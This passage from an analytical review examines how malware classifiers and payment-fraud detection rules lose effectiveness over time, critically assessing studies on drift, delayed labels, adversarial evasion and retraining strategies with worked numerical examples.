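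They also followed nine common malware families found in every month of the study. For each file, they measured how far its features were from those of the most similar member of the same family in January 2017. No family moved away steadily, with the possible exception of a worm called Ramnit-A. Some outlying files became more distant around July 2017, but most of these increases disappeared a month later. They concluded from the two results that techniques for evading learned models did not appear to be widespread.

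The result for the nine families calls for some caution, because families that stay recognizable for 16 months are likely to be the stable ones. Harang and Ducau tracked only malware that still had its family name. If a malware author changed a program so much that Sophos's products no longer recognized the family, the new version would have received another name or a generic one and dropped out of the comparison.

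The two quarterly rates also cover all files, including harmless ones. New versions of office software or games can look unfamiliar to an old model, so some of the 1 point may be unrelated to malware.

### What confidence shows about detection

The study doesn't report how the networks' overall detection rates changed. Confidence is not a substitute for detection rates, because a network can be unsure about a malicious file and still flag it, or be confident and wrong.

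The second case matters most for evasion. If a malware author pads a program with so much code from ordinary software that the network classifies it as harmless, the network may do so with high confidence, because the file closely resembles the harmless files in the training data. Successful evasion of this kind would increase the share of files that look familiar and make the world look more stable. The slow trends therefore can't rule out evasion, although they do count against malware authors having constantly produced programs that looked new.

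The researchers did compare confidence with detection for two families. WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, was absent from the January 2017 files. The January network still had high confidence scores for 55.9% of the later WannaCry files, and it flagged more than 99.9% of those. Harang and Ducau think WannaCry probably resembled earlier ransomware. HWorld, which was also missing from the January files, seemed to resemble them much less. The network had high confidence scores for only 2.75% of HWorld files and flagged 94.3% of those.

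We don't know how the January network did on the remaining samples. If it missed them all, it caught about 56% of WannaCry and 3% of HWorld, and if it flagged them all, it caught nearly all of both. These ranges are too wide to give a detection rate, but even 56% of WannaCry is notable for a model that had never seen the family, since a list of hashes from January would have caught none of it.

Old models improved quickly once their training data included examples of the WannaCry and HWorld families. One network was trained on a single month of data from late summer 2017, which contained less than a tenth of the files from either family, yet it made high-confidence predictions for 97.65% of all WannaCry files and 99.96% of all HWorld files.

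### Measurements from 2026

In *AsmRAG*, Karbab (2026) measured how the performance of three Windows malware detectors changed between June 2023 and December 2024. One was EMBER, a common baseline that describes each file with 2,381 numbers, such as counts of byte values and details from its header, and classifies it with decision trees. Karbab trained EMBER on files that first appeared before June 2022 and tested it on four successive groups of files. Its F1 score fell from 0.948 in the first group to 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905 in the next three.

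A loss of about 4 points in 18 months is small, but the test leaves out the first year after training, when a classifier might lose the most. Even the oldest test files were a year newer than the newest training files. All the malware came from 17 families, and none of the programs were packed. The test therefore measured how well EMBER detected new versions of these families, but not how well it detected entirely new kinds of malware or malware disguised by packing, one of the most common methods.

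AsmRAG, Karbab's own detector, uses a language model to compare a program's individual functions with those of known malware. Its F1 score fell only 1.7 points, from 0.968 to 0.951. He takes this as evidence that the purpose of malicious code changes more slowly than its outward form. The idea is reasonable but hard to test using only malware from known families, since such malware is bound to share functions with its predecessors.

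An Android study from the same year found a far larger loss. Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Moirae*, trained several existing classifiers on AndroZoo apps from 2011 to 2016 and tested them on apps from 2017 to 2021. CL-Malware, the most accurate of these overall, fell from 92.46% accuracy in 2017 to 61.50% in 2021. About half the apps in the collection were malicious. If the same was true of each year's apps, guessing would have been about 50% accurate, and CL-Malware lost nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Its designers meant it to keep learning from new apps, but the study apparently tested it without those updates.

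Zeng and colleagues contrast this decline with the results of their own system, Moirae, which runs each app for two minutes on a simulated phone. Language models then examine the screenshots, the sequence of screens and the system functions that the app calls. The researchers did not train Moirae on labelled apps, and its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% in all five years. They conclude that it largely avoids the effects of concept drift.

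That conclusion depends on when the language models were last trained. The main results use MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.1, and the paper gives no training dates for either. Both are recent, so their training text very probably extends well past 2021 and may include security companies' reports on the malware in the test. If so, the test breaks the first TESSERACT constraint. All five test years would predate the end of the models' training, so steady accuracy across them would show little about how Moirae would perform on the malware of the next five years. Testing it on apps that appeared after the models' training ended would show whether its accuracy holds on new malware.

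The two systems were also tested on different proportions of malware, which weakens the comparison. The scores that Zeng and colleagues report for 2017 to 2021 are arithmetically possible only if about 25% of the apps in Moirae's test were malicious, against about 50% in CL-Malware's. A smaller share of malware tends to raise accuracy and lower F1, which probably explains why Moirae has the better accuracy (89.2% against 84.9%) but the worse F1 score (0.80 against 0.85). If half the apps had been malicious in both tests and each system had kept its detection and false alarm rates, Moirae's accuracy would have been about 87%, only about two points above CL-Malware's.

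Windows classifiers can also decay much more than EMBER did in Karbab's test. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 of them on about 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier. They tested each one on files randomly held out from the same collection, then on 125,921 files dated January 2019 to April 2022. The table shows five of the 30.

| Classifier | What it examines | F1, random split | F1, 2019–2022 |
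|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Features that experts chose | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| NGramConv | Raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| BBDnn | Raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| ResNet18 | The file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 |

EMBER and MalConv scored the same on the random split, so a buyer could not have told from that test that one would lose effectiveness much more slowly than the other.

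The difference between the two columns mixes the effects of time and a change of source, because the later files came from another collection with its own seven malware families. As the experiment with Android markets showed, a new source alone can cause a large drop. The dates are also doubtful, since they come from a field in each file that malware authors can set to anything. Ponte and colleagues discarded the impossible dates. They considered using the dates on which VirusTotal received the files, but it had dates for only a third of the files, and nearly half of those were later than the collection.

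The last column gives a weighted average instead of an AUT. Ponte and colleagues object that AUT counts a period with a handful of files as heavily as one with thousands, so they weight each four-month score by its number of files. If the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 came from periods with 1,000, 1,000 and 8,000 files, the AUT would still be 0.7, but the weighted average would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. The weighted average is less sensitive to months with very few files. However, it depends more on how many files happened to be collected each month, so saving many files from a month when the classifier did badly would make it look worse.

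The two EMBER results, 0.905 in one study and 0.78 in the other, come from models that use the same features and similar decision trees. But the studies differ in the age and source of the training files, the malware families and the averaging method, so the results can't be treated as two points on one decay curve.

### Why learned models may last longer than signatures

Changing one byte defeats a file hash but barely affects most of a learned model's features. EMBER, for example, counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. A one-byte change shifts two of those counts by one and leaves nearly all the other features the same.

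This may explain how Cisco could find that most Locky files were less than a day old while Harang and Ducau, at around the same time, found that malware families were hardly changing. Criminals were constantly releasing new files, but many were probably close copies of old ones, which a learned model would recognize.

Like a spam filter with many small rules, a learned model can also lose several useful features before its verdict changes. This protection is weaker when the model relies mostly on a few features, as Pendlebury and colleagues suspect DREBIN does, or when a malware author repacks the whole program.

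Learned classifiers most clearly outlast signatures that are hashes. Generic signatures caught about half of new files in AV-Comparatives' frozen tests of 2010. None of these studies ran generic signatures and a learned classifier on the same files, so it is still unknown how much longer a learned classifier lasts than a good generic signature.

### Android and Windows

Accuracy fell most steeply in an Android study and least steeply in a Windows one, but none of these studies tested both platforms. A real difference is still plausible because Android classifiers often rely on the names of system functions, which change as Google revises the system and developers adopt new libraries. Harmless apps change along with malicious ones, so what the classifier learned about either can become outdated. The Windows program format has changed less. Every program still starts with a header kept for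 compatibility with DOS, and many of EMBER's features describe file structure.

The supply of files also differs. Some Windows viruses copy themselves into other programs, and some tools alter a malicious file just enough to give it a new hash. A month's collection can contain thousands of these near-copies, which an old model detects easily. Archives such as AndroZoo collect their files from app markets, which may contain fewer near-copies.

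But differences in test design alone could produce this contrast between platforms. Zeng and colleagues followed their classifiers for five years, while Karbab followed his for a year and a half. Karbab's Windows malware all came from known families, whereas new families steadily replaced old ones in the Transcendent collection. When Ponte and colleagues tested Windows classifiers over a longer period and on files from a different source, several did as badly as the Android ones.

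### How much of the drift is deliberate

None of these studies shows a malware writer changing a program because a learned classifier had caught it. DREBIN and MaMaDroid were research projects, and Android malware writers in 2015, like the spammers in old mail archives, mainly had to evade other detectors, such as Google's own checks and commercial antivirus products. Some of their changes, such as switching from sending expensive text messages to showing unwanted advertisements, may have had nothing to do with detection.

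Chow and colleagues cite earlier work that found new malware families to be a major cause of drift in the Transcendent dataset. A new family can come from an existing gang responding to better detection or from newcomers with a different scheme. The studies count the families but don't record why they appeared.

Researchers' labeling methods probably hide some of the deliberate drift. A typical Android dataset labels an app malicious if several VirusTotal engines flag it and harmless if none do, and leaves out the rest. With a threshold of four engines, this excludes over 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one engine flagged. The malware that best evades antivirus products is likely to be among the excluded apps, or even among those labeled harmless.

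Chow and colleagues rebuilt the APIGraph collection, which had originally counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, using lower thresholds. Over the last 18 months of the test, the AUT of a classifier called HCC was 0.84 on the original collection, 0.79 with a threshold of four engines and 0.68 with a threshold of two. An app that only two engines flag may be well-disguised malware or a harmless app that both got wrong, so evasion may not explain the whole difference. Even so, datasets of easily recognized malware can make a classifier seem to age more slowly than it would in use.

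Experiments suggest that deliberate changes to malware could cause larger losses than ordinary drift. Karbab compiled the source code of five malware families with different optimization settings, which changes the machine code but not what the program does. EMBER was trained on versions compiled with every setting except the one being tested. It scored 0.93 on programs compiled without optimization and 0.76 on those compiled with the most aggressive setting. The 17-point difference is about four times what EMBER lost in 18 months of ordinary drift, and a malware author with the source code can change the setting in seconds.

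Ponte and colleagues attacked their classifiers with a program that altered malicious files, checked the response and kept the most successful changes, for up to 500 attempts per file. They scored resistance from 0 to 1. NGramConv, which had the second-best score on the files from 2019 to 2022, got only 0.06, while EMBER got 0.80. A classifier that had held up comparatively well for years while attackers targeted other products could thus fail almost completely when attacked directly.

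## Fraud: decay when the truth arrives late

A bank can't tell whether its fraud rules still work until customers notice payments they didn't make, and it may never learn whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent. Malware researchers, by contrast, can wait a few months and recheck a file before they label it. There are few published measurements of how quickly fraud rules lose effectiveness, and most don't separate the effect of age from other factors, though companies that sell fraud detection often describe rules as short-lived.

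### How a payment gets a decision

An online shop usually has to decide whether to accept a payment within 20 to 1,000 milliseconds, according to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Microsoft. If the fraud detection system takes too long, the payment generally goes through.

*ARMS*, a 2020 paper by Aparício, Barata and colleagues at Feedzai, describes how fraud detection systems typically work. Feedzai runs such systems for banks and shops. A learned model first gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, usually an estimate of the probability of fraud. Hand-written rules then combine the score with other facts about the payment to determine whether to accept it, decline it or send it to a human analyst. When several rules match, the one with the highest priority determines the action.

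Suppose a $900 laptop order gets a score of 0.62 and matches three rules. The lowest-priority rule sends any score above 0.5 to an analyst. The second declines orders over $500 to a new address. The highest-priority rule accepts customers who have held an account for five years, so the order goes through. A thief who has taken over an old account would also get through, however good the other two rules are. Rules can also put a card or an email address on a blacklist that other rules check, so switching off one rule may weaken another.

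*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the instant check favours precision over recall, because blocking an honest payment annoys the customer, and that it misses a large part of fraud. After the payment, a slower model examines the card's recent history and raises further alerts. Investigators review these alerts and block the card if they confirm fraud.

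Mao and colleagues list three kinds of feedback that a company can use as labels. Analysts' decisions usually arrive within minutes or hours. The system's own rejections are available immediately but less reliable, because nobody has checked them. Chargebacks, the refunds that banks claim from a shop after a cardholder disputes a payment, can take weeks or months. Even a chargeback doesn't prove theft. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) notes that some people dispute purchases they made themselves, a practice called friendly fraud.

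### How late labels hide decay

Nguyen and colleagues measured the delay on a working fraud detection system. Investigators or the bank blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. By the end of the first day, about 70% of the cards had made at least three more payments. These figures cover only cards that someone eventually recognized as defrauded, so they leave out the slowest cases.

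*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". As an invented example of the problems it can cause, suppose criminals make 100 fraudulent payments every week. By the end of the week, analysts confirm the ones the system flagged. The missed ones come to light only through chargebacks, 10% of them by the end of the week, half after four more weeks and all after ten. The system normally catches 80 of the 100, but then fraudsters find a gap in the rules and it catches only 60.

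| When the company calculates the detection rate | Normal week | Week after fraudsters find the gap |
|---|---|---|
| End of the week | 80 of 82 known frauds (98%) | 60 of 64 (94%) |
| Four weeks later | 80 of 90 (89%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Ten weeks later | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Detection has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the company at first sees a fall of only four, which could easily be chance. A manager who compares the new week's 94% with an older week's final 80% would even conclude that detection had improved. Comparing weeks at the same age avoids that mistake, but the company must still wait a month to see a drop of 14 points.

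The early figures are incomplete and also too high, because the system's own decision affects how soon a label arrives. The company learns about its successes in days and its failures in weeks. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates this case from a simpler one, in which the delay has nothing to do with the decision or the label and the running estimate only lags behind the truth.

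While companies wait for labels, they can monitor payments for changes. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that this reveals a new kind of fraud only if the fraud also changes the mix of payments. A thief who buys what honest customers buy, in similar amounts, changes the mix very little. The mix also changes a great deal during a summer sale, even if fraud does not.

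The Chinese online retailer JD.com uses a different early indicator, the share of a language model's analyses that human experts accept. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which the model writes analyses of suspicious cases and the experts accept or correct them. JD.com retrains the model when the seven-day average of this share drops 5% below its last stable level, for example from 82% to 78%. Over 90 days, performance decayed and recovered twice, with one retraining triggered on day 32.

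This is one of the few published indications of how soon a deployed fraud system needs attention, but it doesn't measure how much fraud JD.com caught. Experts review only cases that already look suspicious, so the acceptance rate could stay the same if fraudsters learned to avoid suspicion altogether. Lu and colleagues take the gradual recovery over about seven days as a sign that the update worked. But a seven-day average would climb for seven days even if the model had recovered overnight, so the slope doesn't show how quickly it recovered.

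### Payments that never get a label

Waiting doesn't help with payments that the system declines automatically. No money changes hands, so no cardholder disputes the payment and no chargeback arrives.

Suppose a rule declines 1,000 payments a month. When an analyst wrote it, 600 of them were fraudulent. A year later, fraudsters have changed tactics and honest customers have taken up the habit that the rule looks for, so it still declines 1,000 payments but only 100 are fraudulent. Many of the honest customers will use another card or another shop instead of complaining. If 5% of them complain, the company gets 45 calls a month instead of 20, and someone would have to connect those calls with this rule.

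The company could find out by accepting a random sample, say 2% or 20 of the 1,000 payments, and waiting for chargebacks. If two turned out to be fraudulent, the true share would probably lie between 1% and 32%. That would rule out the original 60% but wouldn't show whether the share was 10% or 25%. The test costs the most while the rule still works well. At the original rate, 12 of the 20 payments would be fraudulent, and at $200 each the company would lose up to $2,400 a month.

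Without such a sample, a model can learn from its own mistakes. If the company labels every declined payment as fraud and retrains on those labels, the new model will decline the same honest customers with greater confidence. Analysts' decisions are better evidence, but they cover only the payments the system sent them. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a compromise that combines two classifiers. One is trained on recent alerts that investigators have checked, so it keeps up with new tactics among flagged payments. The other is trained on older payments whose labels arrived late, including fraud that nobody flagged.

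### FICO's comparison of two Falcon models

FICO, the credit score company, sells card issuers a fraud detection system called Falcon. FICO's blog post *Closing the Gap on Fraud Model Degradation* compares two versions of Falcon's neural network on payments from April 2008 to March 2009. FICO built one on data from that period and the other on data from outside it. The second model detected 9% fewer defrauded accounts.

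Both models ran at an account false-positive ratio of 10 to 1, so they flagged ten honest accounts for every defrauded one they found. If the first model found 600 of 1,000 defrauded accounts, the second would have found 546. Because the ratio is fixed, both have the same precision, but the first would raise 6,000 false alarms and the second 5,460.

FICO simulated ageing by changing the training period, but it doesn't say how far the second model's data was from the test year, or whether it came before or after. "Outside" the year could mean the months before April 2008, several years earlier, or even the period after March 2009. The post therefore doesn't support reading the 9% as the loss from a year or so of ageing.

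Any half-life estimate depends heavily on the gap. With a floor of zero, a 9% loss gives a half-life of 22 months if it happened over three months, but almost 15 years if it happened over two years.

The 9% may also overstate the effect of age, because FICO tested the better model on the same period it was built on. The company acknowledges that this is why the model did well. A bank wouldn't have this advantage, since it can't train a model on fraud that hasn't happened yet. A fairer comparison would use a fresh model built just before April 2008, and might show a smaller difference.

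FICO also sells "adaptive analytics", which adjust the network's score as new fraud appears. Adding them to the weaker model raised detection by 12.5%. In the example, that would bring the model from 546 accounts to 614, slightly more than the 600 found by the model trained on the test year. FICO's *How can fraud models combat new tricks?* reports a gain of nearly 20% in another test at the same false-positive ratio. Both gains are a vendor's results for its own product. However, a larger loss from ageing could have helped FICO sell more, so a loss as low as 9% is at least not an obvious exaggeration.

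### Calendar effects and new tactics

Mao and colleagues also compared how a static model performed on payments from its training period and on payments from outside that period. They write that the model did "much worse than expected" on the second set. Their paper shows this decay as a pair of curves but does not establish its rate, because it does not state the size of the fall or the time between the two sets.

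Their solution was to give the model fresh fraud statistics without retraining it. Every day, the system recalculates the share of fraudulent payments for each product, email provider, billing country and device type over the last four weeks and the last eight. If the four-week rate for a product rises above the eight-week rate, fraudsters have probably begun to target it. The model takes these rates as inputs, so it can become stricter about that product.

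For two of Microsoft's business partners, this raised the detection rate by 2.2% and 12.3% in relative terms, with false alarms held at 0.5% of legitimate payments. But the researchers chose the test payments at random from the same months as the training payments, which hides decay, as random splits did in the malware studies. The gains may therefore understate how much the new inputs help a static model detect attacks that began after its training. The recent fraud rates also rely on chargebacks, so they miss part of a new attack until cardholders complain.

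As with spam, a detector's score can fall because legitimate behaviour changes. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured how much payments changed from day to day. They used in-person payments made with Belgian credit cards over the 92 days from 1 March to 31 May 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day, then tested how accurately it identified which of the two days other payments came from. The more its accuracy exceeded chance, the more payments on the two days differed.

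The days fell into four groups that matched the Belgian calendar almost perfectly: ordinary working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays, when most shops were closed; and the weekdays of the Easter school holidays. The school holidays alone would therefore have changed the kind of payments that a model trained in early March had to classify in April.

The method could hardly have detected any adaptation by fraudsters, because it didn't use the fraud labels and fraud is rare. Wickramanayake and colleagues put it at under 1% of payments in general. At a rate of 0.5%, the 5,000 test payments from one day would include 25 fraudulent ones, too few to have much effect on whether a classifier can recognize the day.

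Lucas and colleagues also trained fraud detectors, each on one week of data. They left a week's gap, because investigators need about that long to supply labels, and tested each detector on the week after the gap. The scores below show how misleading a single comparison can be. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all detection rates and is 1 for a perfect detector.

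| Test week in 2015 | Score | Score when the detector also knew the type of day |
|---|---|---|
| 16–22 March | 0.190 | 0.175 |
| 23–29 March | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| 30 March–5 April | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| 6–12 April | 0.256 | 0.273 |
| 13–19 April | 0.131 | 0.126 |

The score fell by more than half between the second and third weeks, although the training data were equally old in both tests. Someone who had frozen a detector in early March and checked it only in those two weeks could have reported severe decay. Adding the type of day as an input raised the average score only from 0.199 to 0.204, so day type, as recorded, explains little of the difference between weeks. Chance and changes in the share of fraud may explain more.

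*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* calls for methods that can separate fraudsters' gradual adaptation from the sudden shifts that follow a change to a shop's website. Speed may not reliably separate them. Mao and colleagues describe fraudsters who find a weakness and quickly place a huge number of orders, which would look as sudden as a redesign. A better test would compare the same season in successive years and look at fraudulent and honest payments separately, which again requires labels.

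### A static model over four windows

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, October 2026) reports a clear fall in a fraud detector's score, but its tests suggest that fraudsters' adaptation was not the cause. Ozechi sorted 590,540 payments by time, trained a detector on the first 60% and tested it on the rest in four equal windows. Without retraining, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. The data come from IEEE-CIS, a public dataset released on the data-science website Kaggle in 2019, and Ozechi doesn't say whether the payments are real or synthetic. Ozechi divided the windows by number of payments, not by date, so the fall can't be converted into a half-life in days.

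The detector was weak from the start, with an F1 score of 0.27. If its precision and detection rate were equal, it would have missed 73% of fraud, and 73% of its alerts would have been false. Flagging every payment in the first window would have scored 0.08. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which learns without labels. It repeatedly splits the data at random and flags payments that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. This finds unusual payments, many of which are legitimate.

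Part of the fall comes from the drop in the share of fraud, from 4.32% in the first window to 3.75% in the last. If the detector's precision and detection rate both started at 27%, and its detection and false alarm rates then stayed the same, the rarer fraud would have lowered its F1 from 0.27 to about 0.255, roughly a fifth of the reported fall. The rest must have another cause. The score fell even between the third and fourth windows, when the share of fraud rose from 3.13% to 3.75%.

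Ozechi attributes the decline to changes in the payments, not in how fraud differs from honest behaviour. More than half of the features had shifted significantly in every window. But unlike the Isolation Forest, a second model learned from fraud labels, and it showed no significant loss in any of the four windows. Another test found no "concept drift", the term Ozechi reserves for a change in the relationship between the features and the labels. This evidence suggests that the Isolation Forest declined because what counted as a normal payment had changed. Such tests can miss a small new kind of fraud, but these found no evidence that fraudsters caused the decline.

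Ozechi also trained a new detector on each of the four windows. The retrained detectors scored between 6% and 10% higher than the static one, but their scores did not fall more slowly. F1 fell by 24% to 30% across all the models, with the static model at the low end, at 24%. Ozechi concludes that retraining reduces the loss without stopping it, but the reported figures show only that retraining raised the scores.

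Some of the comparisons would also be impossible in practice. The best score in the first window, 0.30, came from a detector trained on data from the third, which would not have been available yet. The last window is a fair test of that detector, which scored 0.22 there against the static model's 0.20.

### Reweighting risk scores at Amazon

The studies so far treat fraudsters' behaviour as an outside influence on a model. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system at Amazon designed on the assumption that fraudsters are probing it. Several programs each give an order a risk score. The system weights each program, combines the scores, and decides whether to accept the order or send it to an investigator.

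The dividing line depends on the order's value as well as its risk. Let v be the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost to fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. FraudFox accepts an order if its probability of fraud is below

(c + f + v × m) / (v × (m + d) + f)

With a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, an investigation cost of $5 and an annoyance cost of $20, the system accepts a $50 order if the fraud probability is at most 43%, and a $500 order only if it is at most 14%.

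Fraudsters who test the system will tend to find this line and place orders just on the safe side of it. FraudFox therefore learns most from orders near the line. When it finds out whether an order was fraudulent, it gives that example a weight of

β × e^(−α × D)

where D is the order's distance from the line, and α and β are settings that the operators choose. With α = 10 and β = 1, an order at a distance of 0.02 has a weight of 0.82, and one at a distance of 0.3 has a weight of 0.05. The adversary-aware spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues used a similar idea, since it became suspicious of messages that looked like disguised spam.

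The system then compares its prediction with the outcome. If it had put the probability of fraud at 30% and the order was fraudulent, it gives more weight to the programs that had rated the order as risky. The size of the change depends on the uncertainty in the existing weights, which FraudFox tracks with a method called an extended Kalman filter. FraudFox can also increase this uncertainty so that new examples count for more and old ones for less.

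Butler and colleagues report that fraud losses visibly fell after Amazon introduced the system. Their chart compares losses with and without the reweighting, but they don't state the size of the reduction or show how much of it came from the extra weight near the line, the part aimed at fraudsters who adapt.

They also tested FraudFox on synthetic data with two risk scores, one nearly perfect and the other nearly useless, that swapped places at step 30. A model with fixed weights kept making large errors, while both versions of FraudFox recovered, the one with forgetting more quickly. This confirms that the updating works after a single abrupt change, but nothing in the data responded to the new weights as an opponent would. In real use the system also has to wait for labels before it can adjust, and the label for a missed fraud may take weeks to arrive.

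### Where the fraud goes

Fraudsters can respond to a good rule by switching targets. Mao and colleagues saw attacks move between products. They scored each product by dividing its share of fraudulent purchases by its share of legitimate ones and taking the natural logarithm. A product that accounts for 12% of fraudulent purchases and 3% of legitimate ones scores ln(12/3) = 1.39, and a score above zero means that fraudsters favour the product. Among the ten products studied, B was a target on 1 March, but attackers had abandoned it for G by 15 April.

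That is a quick move, but the paper doesn't connect it to a new rule. Product B may have sold out, or G may have become easier to resell. Showing displacement would require evidence that a defence reduced fraud against B and that the same fraudsters, or at least a matching amount of fraud, then appeared elsewhere.

A chip makes a card hard to copy for use in a shop but gives little protection on a website that asks only for the card's details, so one would expect chips to push fraud online. Nguyen and colleagues cite a European Central Bank figure of €1.8 billion for fraud in 2018 on cards issued in the Single Euro Payments Area, but an overall total can't show whether fraud moved from shops to websites. Separate figures for the two would be more informative, though they would have to allow for the growth of online shopping, which increases online fraud even if thieves don't change their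 methods.

Displacement also makes a rule's record hard to interpret. Suppose a shop starts blocking large orders for gift cards from new accounts, and the rule stops 200 fraudulent orders in its first week. Fraudsters notice and switch to headphones, and a few months later the rule stops five orders a week. It now catches a much smaller share of the shop's fraud, but it may still detect fraudulent gift-card orders as well as it did at first. It may also be the only reason fraudsters don't buy gift cards, and they could return within days if the shop removed it.

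### How long a fraud rule lasts

No published study appears to follow individual fraud rules from introduction to failure. Aparício and colleagues write that rules often perform well at first and become redundant or harmful as fraudsters change their strategies. Their diagram of an alert rule that ends up flagging only legitimate payments illustrates how this could happen, but it is not a measurement.

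They did test how many rules two of Feedzai's clients needed. Their program searched for a smaller set that would perform as well as the original on past payments, and found one with about 50% of the rules for one client and 20% for the other. Some of the rules it left out may have decayed, but some may have duplicated other rules from the day they were written. Others may have been deterrents like the gift-card rule, which contribute little to results on past payments because fraudsters were avoiding them.

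Vendors are more definite. Rippleshot's *3 Ways To Ensure Your Rules Keep Up With Fraud Threats* warns banks that "even the most effective decision rules have a shelf life". Sift, another fraud detection company, says that last quarter's rules are "already partially public knowledge to anyone who's testing against your system". Both statements are plausible, but neither gives a measured lifetime, and both companies benefit if customers believe that hand-written rules expire quickly. Most of the industry's claims about rule decay are similar.

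Secrecy probably helps explain the lack of data. SpamAssassin's developers published every rule, so outsiders could count how many survived each release. A bank that published its rules would show fraudsters how to avoid them. It could still publish how long its rules lasted without revealing what they tested, but to measure this it would need to let through a random sample of the payments it would normally block and wait for the chargebacks.

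## How updating offsets decay, and where it fails

Outside tests that leave the rules unchanged, defenders usually revise a rule before it stops working. Antivirus companies add signatures and banks retrain their models, which raises the detection rate until opponents adapt again. How much this helps depends mainly on how long a rule lasts compared with the time between updates. It also depends on how soon defenders get correct labels and whether opponents can interfere with the updates.

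### Average detection between updates

Suppose a rule decays exponentially with no floor. At time t after an update it catches a share p0 × 2^(−t/h) of attacks, where h is the half-life. If U is the update interval, the average detection rate between updates is the area under this curve from 0 to U, divided by U. The area is p0 × h × (1 − 2^(−U/h)) / ln 2, so

average = p0 × (1 − 2^(−U/h)) / (ln 2 × U/h)

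With weekly updates and a half-life of three days, U/h is 2.33. The numerator is 1 − 0.198 = 0.802 and the denominator is 0.693 × 2.33 = 1.617, so the average is about 50% of the starting rate. The table gives the average as a share of the starting rate for three different half-lives.

| Half-life | Weekly updates | Daily updates | Hourly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
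| 3 days | 50% | 89% | over 99% |
| 0.3 days (about 7 hours) | 6% | 39% | 95% |

With weekly updates, a rule that catches 90% of attacks when new and has a half-life of three days catches 45% on average, and only 18% just before each update. For a given starting rate, the average depends only on the ratio of the update interval U to the half-life h, so if opponents adapt ten times as fast, the defender has to update ten times as often to keep the same average.

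The formula optimistically assumes that each update fully restores the rule. An update can use only attacks that someone has already labelled, and by then opponents may have moved on. If the newest labelled attack is L days old at the update, and the rule has in effect been decaying since then, the average must be multiplied by 2^(−L/h). With a label delay of one week and weekly updates, the average drops from 92% to 79% for a half-life of 30 days, and from 50% to 10% for a half-life of three days. Daily updates would raise that 10% to only 18%, so a defender with slow labels and fast opponents gains little by updating more often.

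### Retraining on everything

The most thorough way to update a learned model is to label every new item and retrain on all of them. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on an initial set of files, then tested it on each new batch before adding that batch to the training data. Each batch covered a month for Windows and a quarter for Android. They set the threshold each time to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless files.

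On Windows files, the model caught 57% of malware on average without retraining and 87% with it. On Android apps, retraining raised the average from 72% to 83%.

Ageing may explain only part of the Windows difference. The 1.5 million files come from two yearly releases of one dataset, and its compilers chose files differently each time, so the second release differed from the training data in selection as well as date. The Android dates are also unclear. The paper dates the training apps to 2017–2021 and the test apps to 2020–2022, which is probably a misprint, since the overlap would spoil the test.

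### Labelling only the most useful files

Few companies could label everything by hand. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an average company can review about 80 files a day. With active learning, analysts use that time to label the new items that should improve the model most. In the simplest version, the model scores all the new files, an analyst labels those with the least certain scores, and the defender retrains the model with those labels. The analyst would label a file with a malware score of 0.51 before one with a score of 0.99, which the model has probably classified correctly already.

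BADGE selects uncertain files that also differ from one another, so that the analyst doesn't spend time on near-copies of one program. Minnei and colleagues compared it with simpler methods. The table shows average F1 scores for the random forest.

| How the defender chose files to label | Windows, 1% labelled | Windows, 10% labelled | Android, 1% labelled | Android, 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
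| At random | 0.767 | 0.865 | 0.780 | 0.814 |
| Least certain | 0.683 | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.836 |
| BADGE | 0.783 | 0.903 | 0.801 | 0.844 |

Without retraining, the scores were 0.663 on Windows and 0.781 on Android. Retraining with every file labelled raised them to 0.914 and 0.861. Labelling only a tenth of the files, chosen with BADGE, achieved 96% of that gain on Windows and 79% on Android. The researchers conclude that active learning can cut labelling costs by up to 90% with comparable performance, which fits the Windows results better than the Android ones.

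With only 1% of the Windows files labelled, picking the files with the least certain predictions worked much worse than picking at random. The researchers suggest that a small batch chosen this way can consist mostly of unusual files that don't represent the rest.

A tenth of 1.5 million files is also up to 150,000 files to label. At 80 a day, that is five years of work for about two years of files. Most companies would have to label only 1% or 2%, or use labels from other antivirus products, including those products' mistakes.

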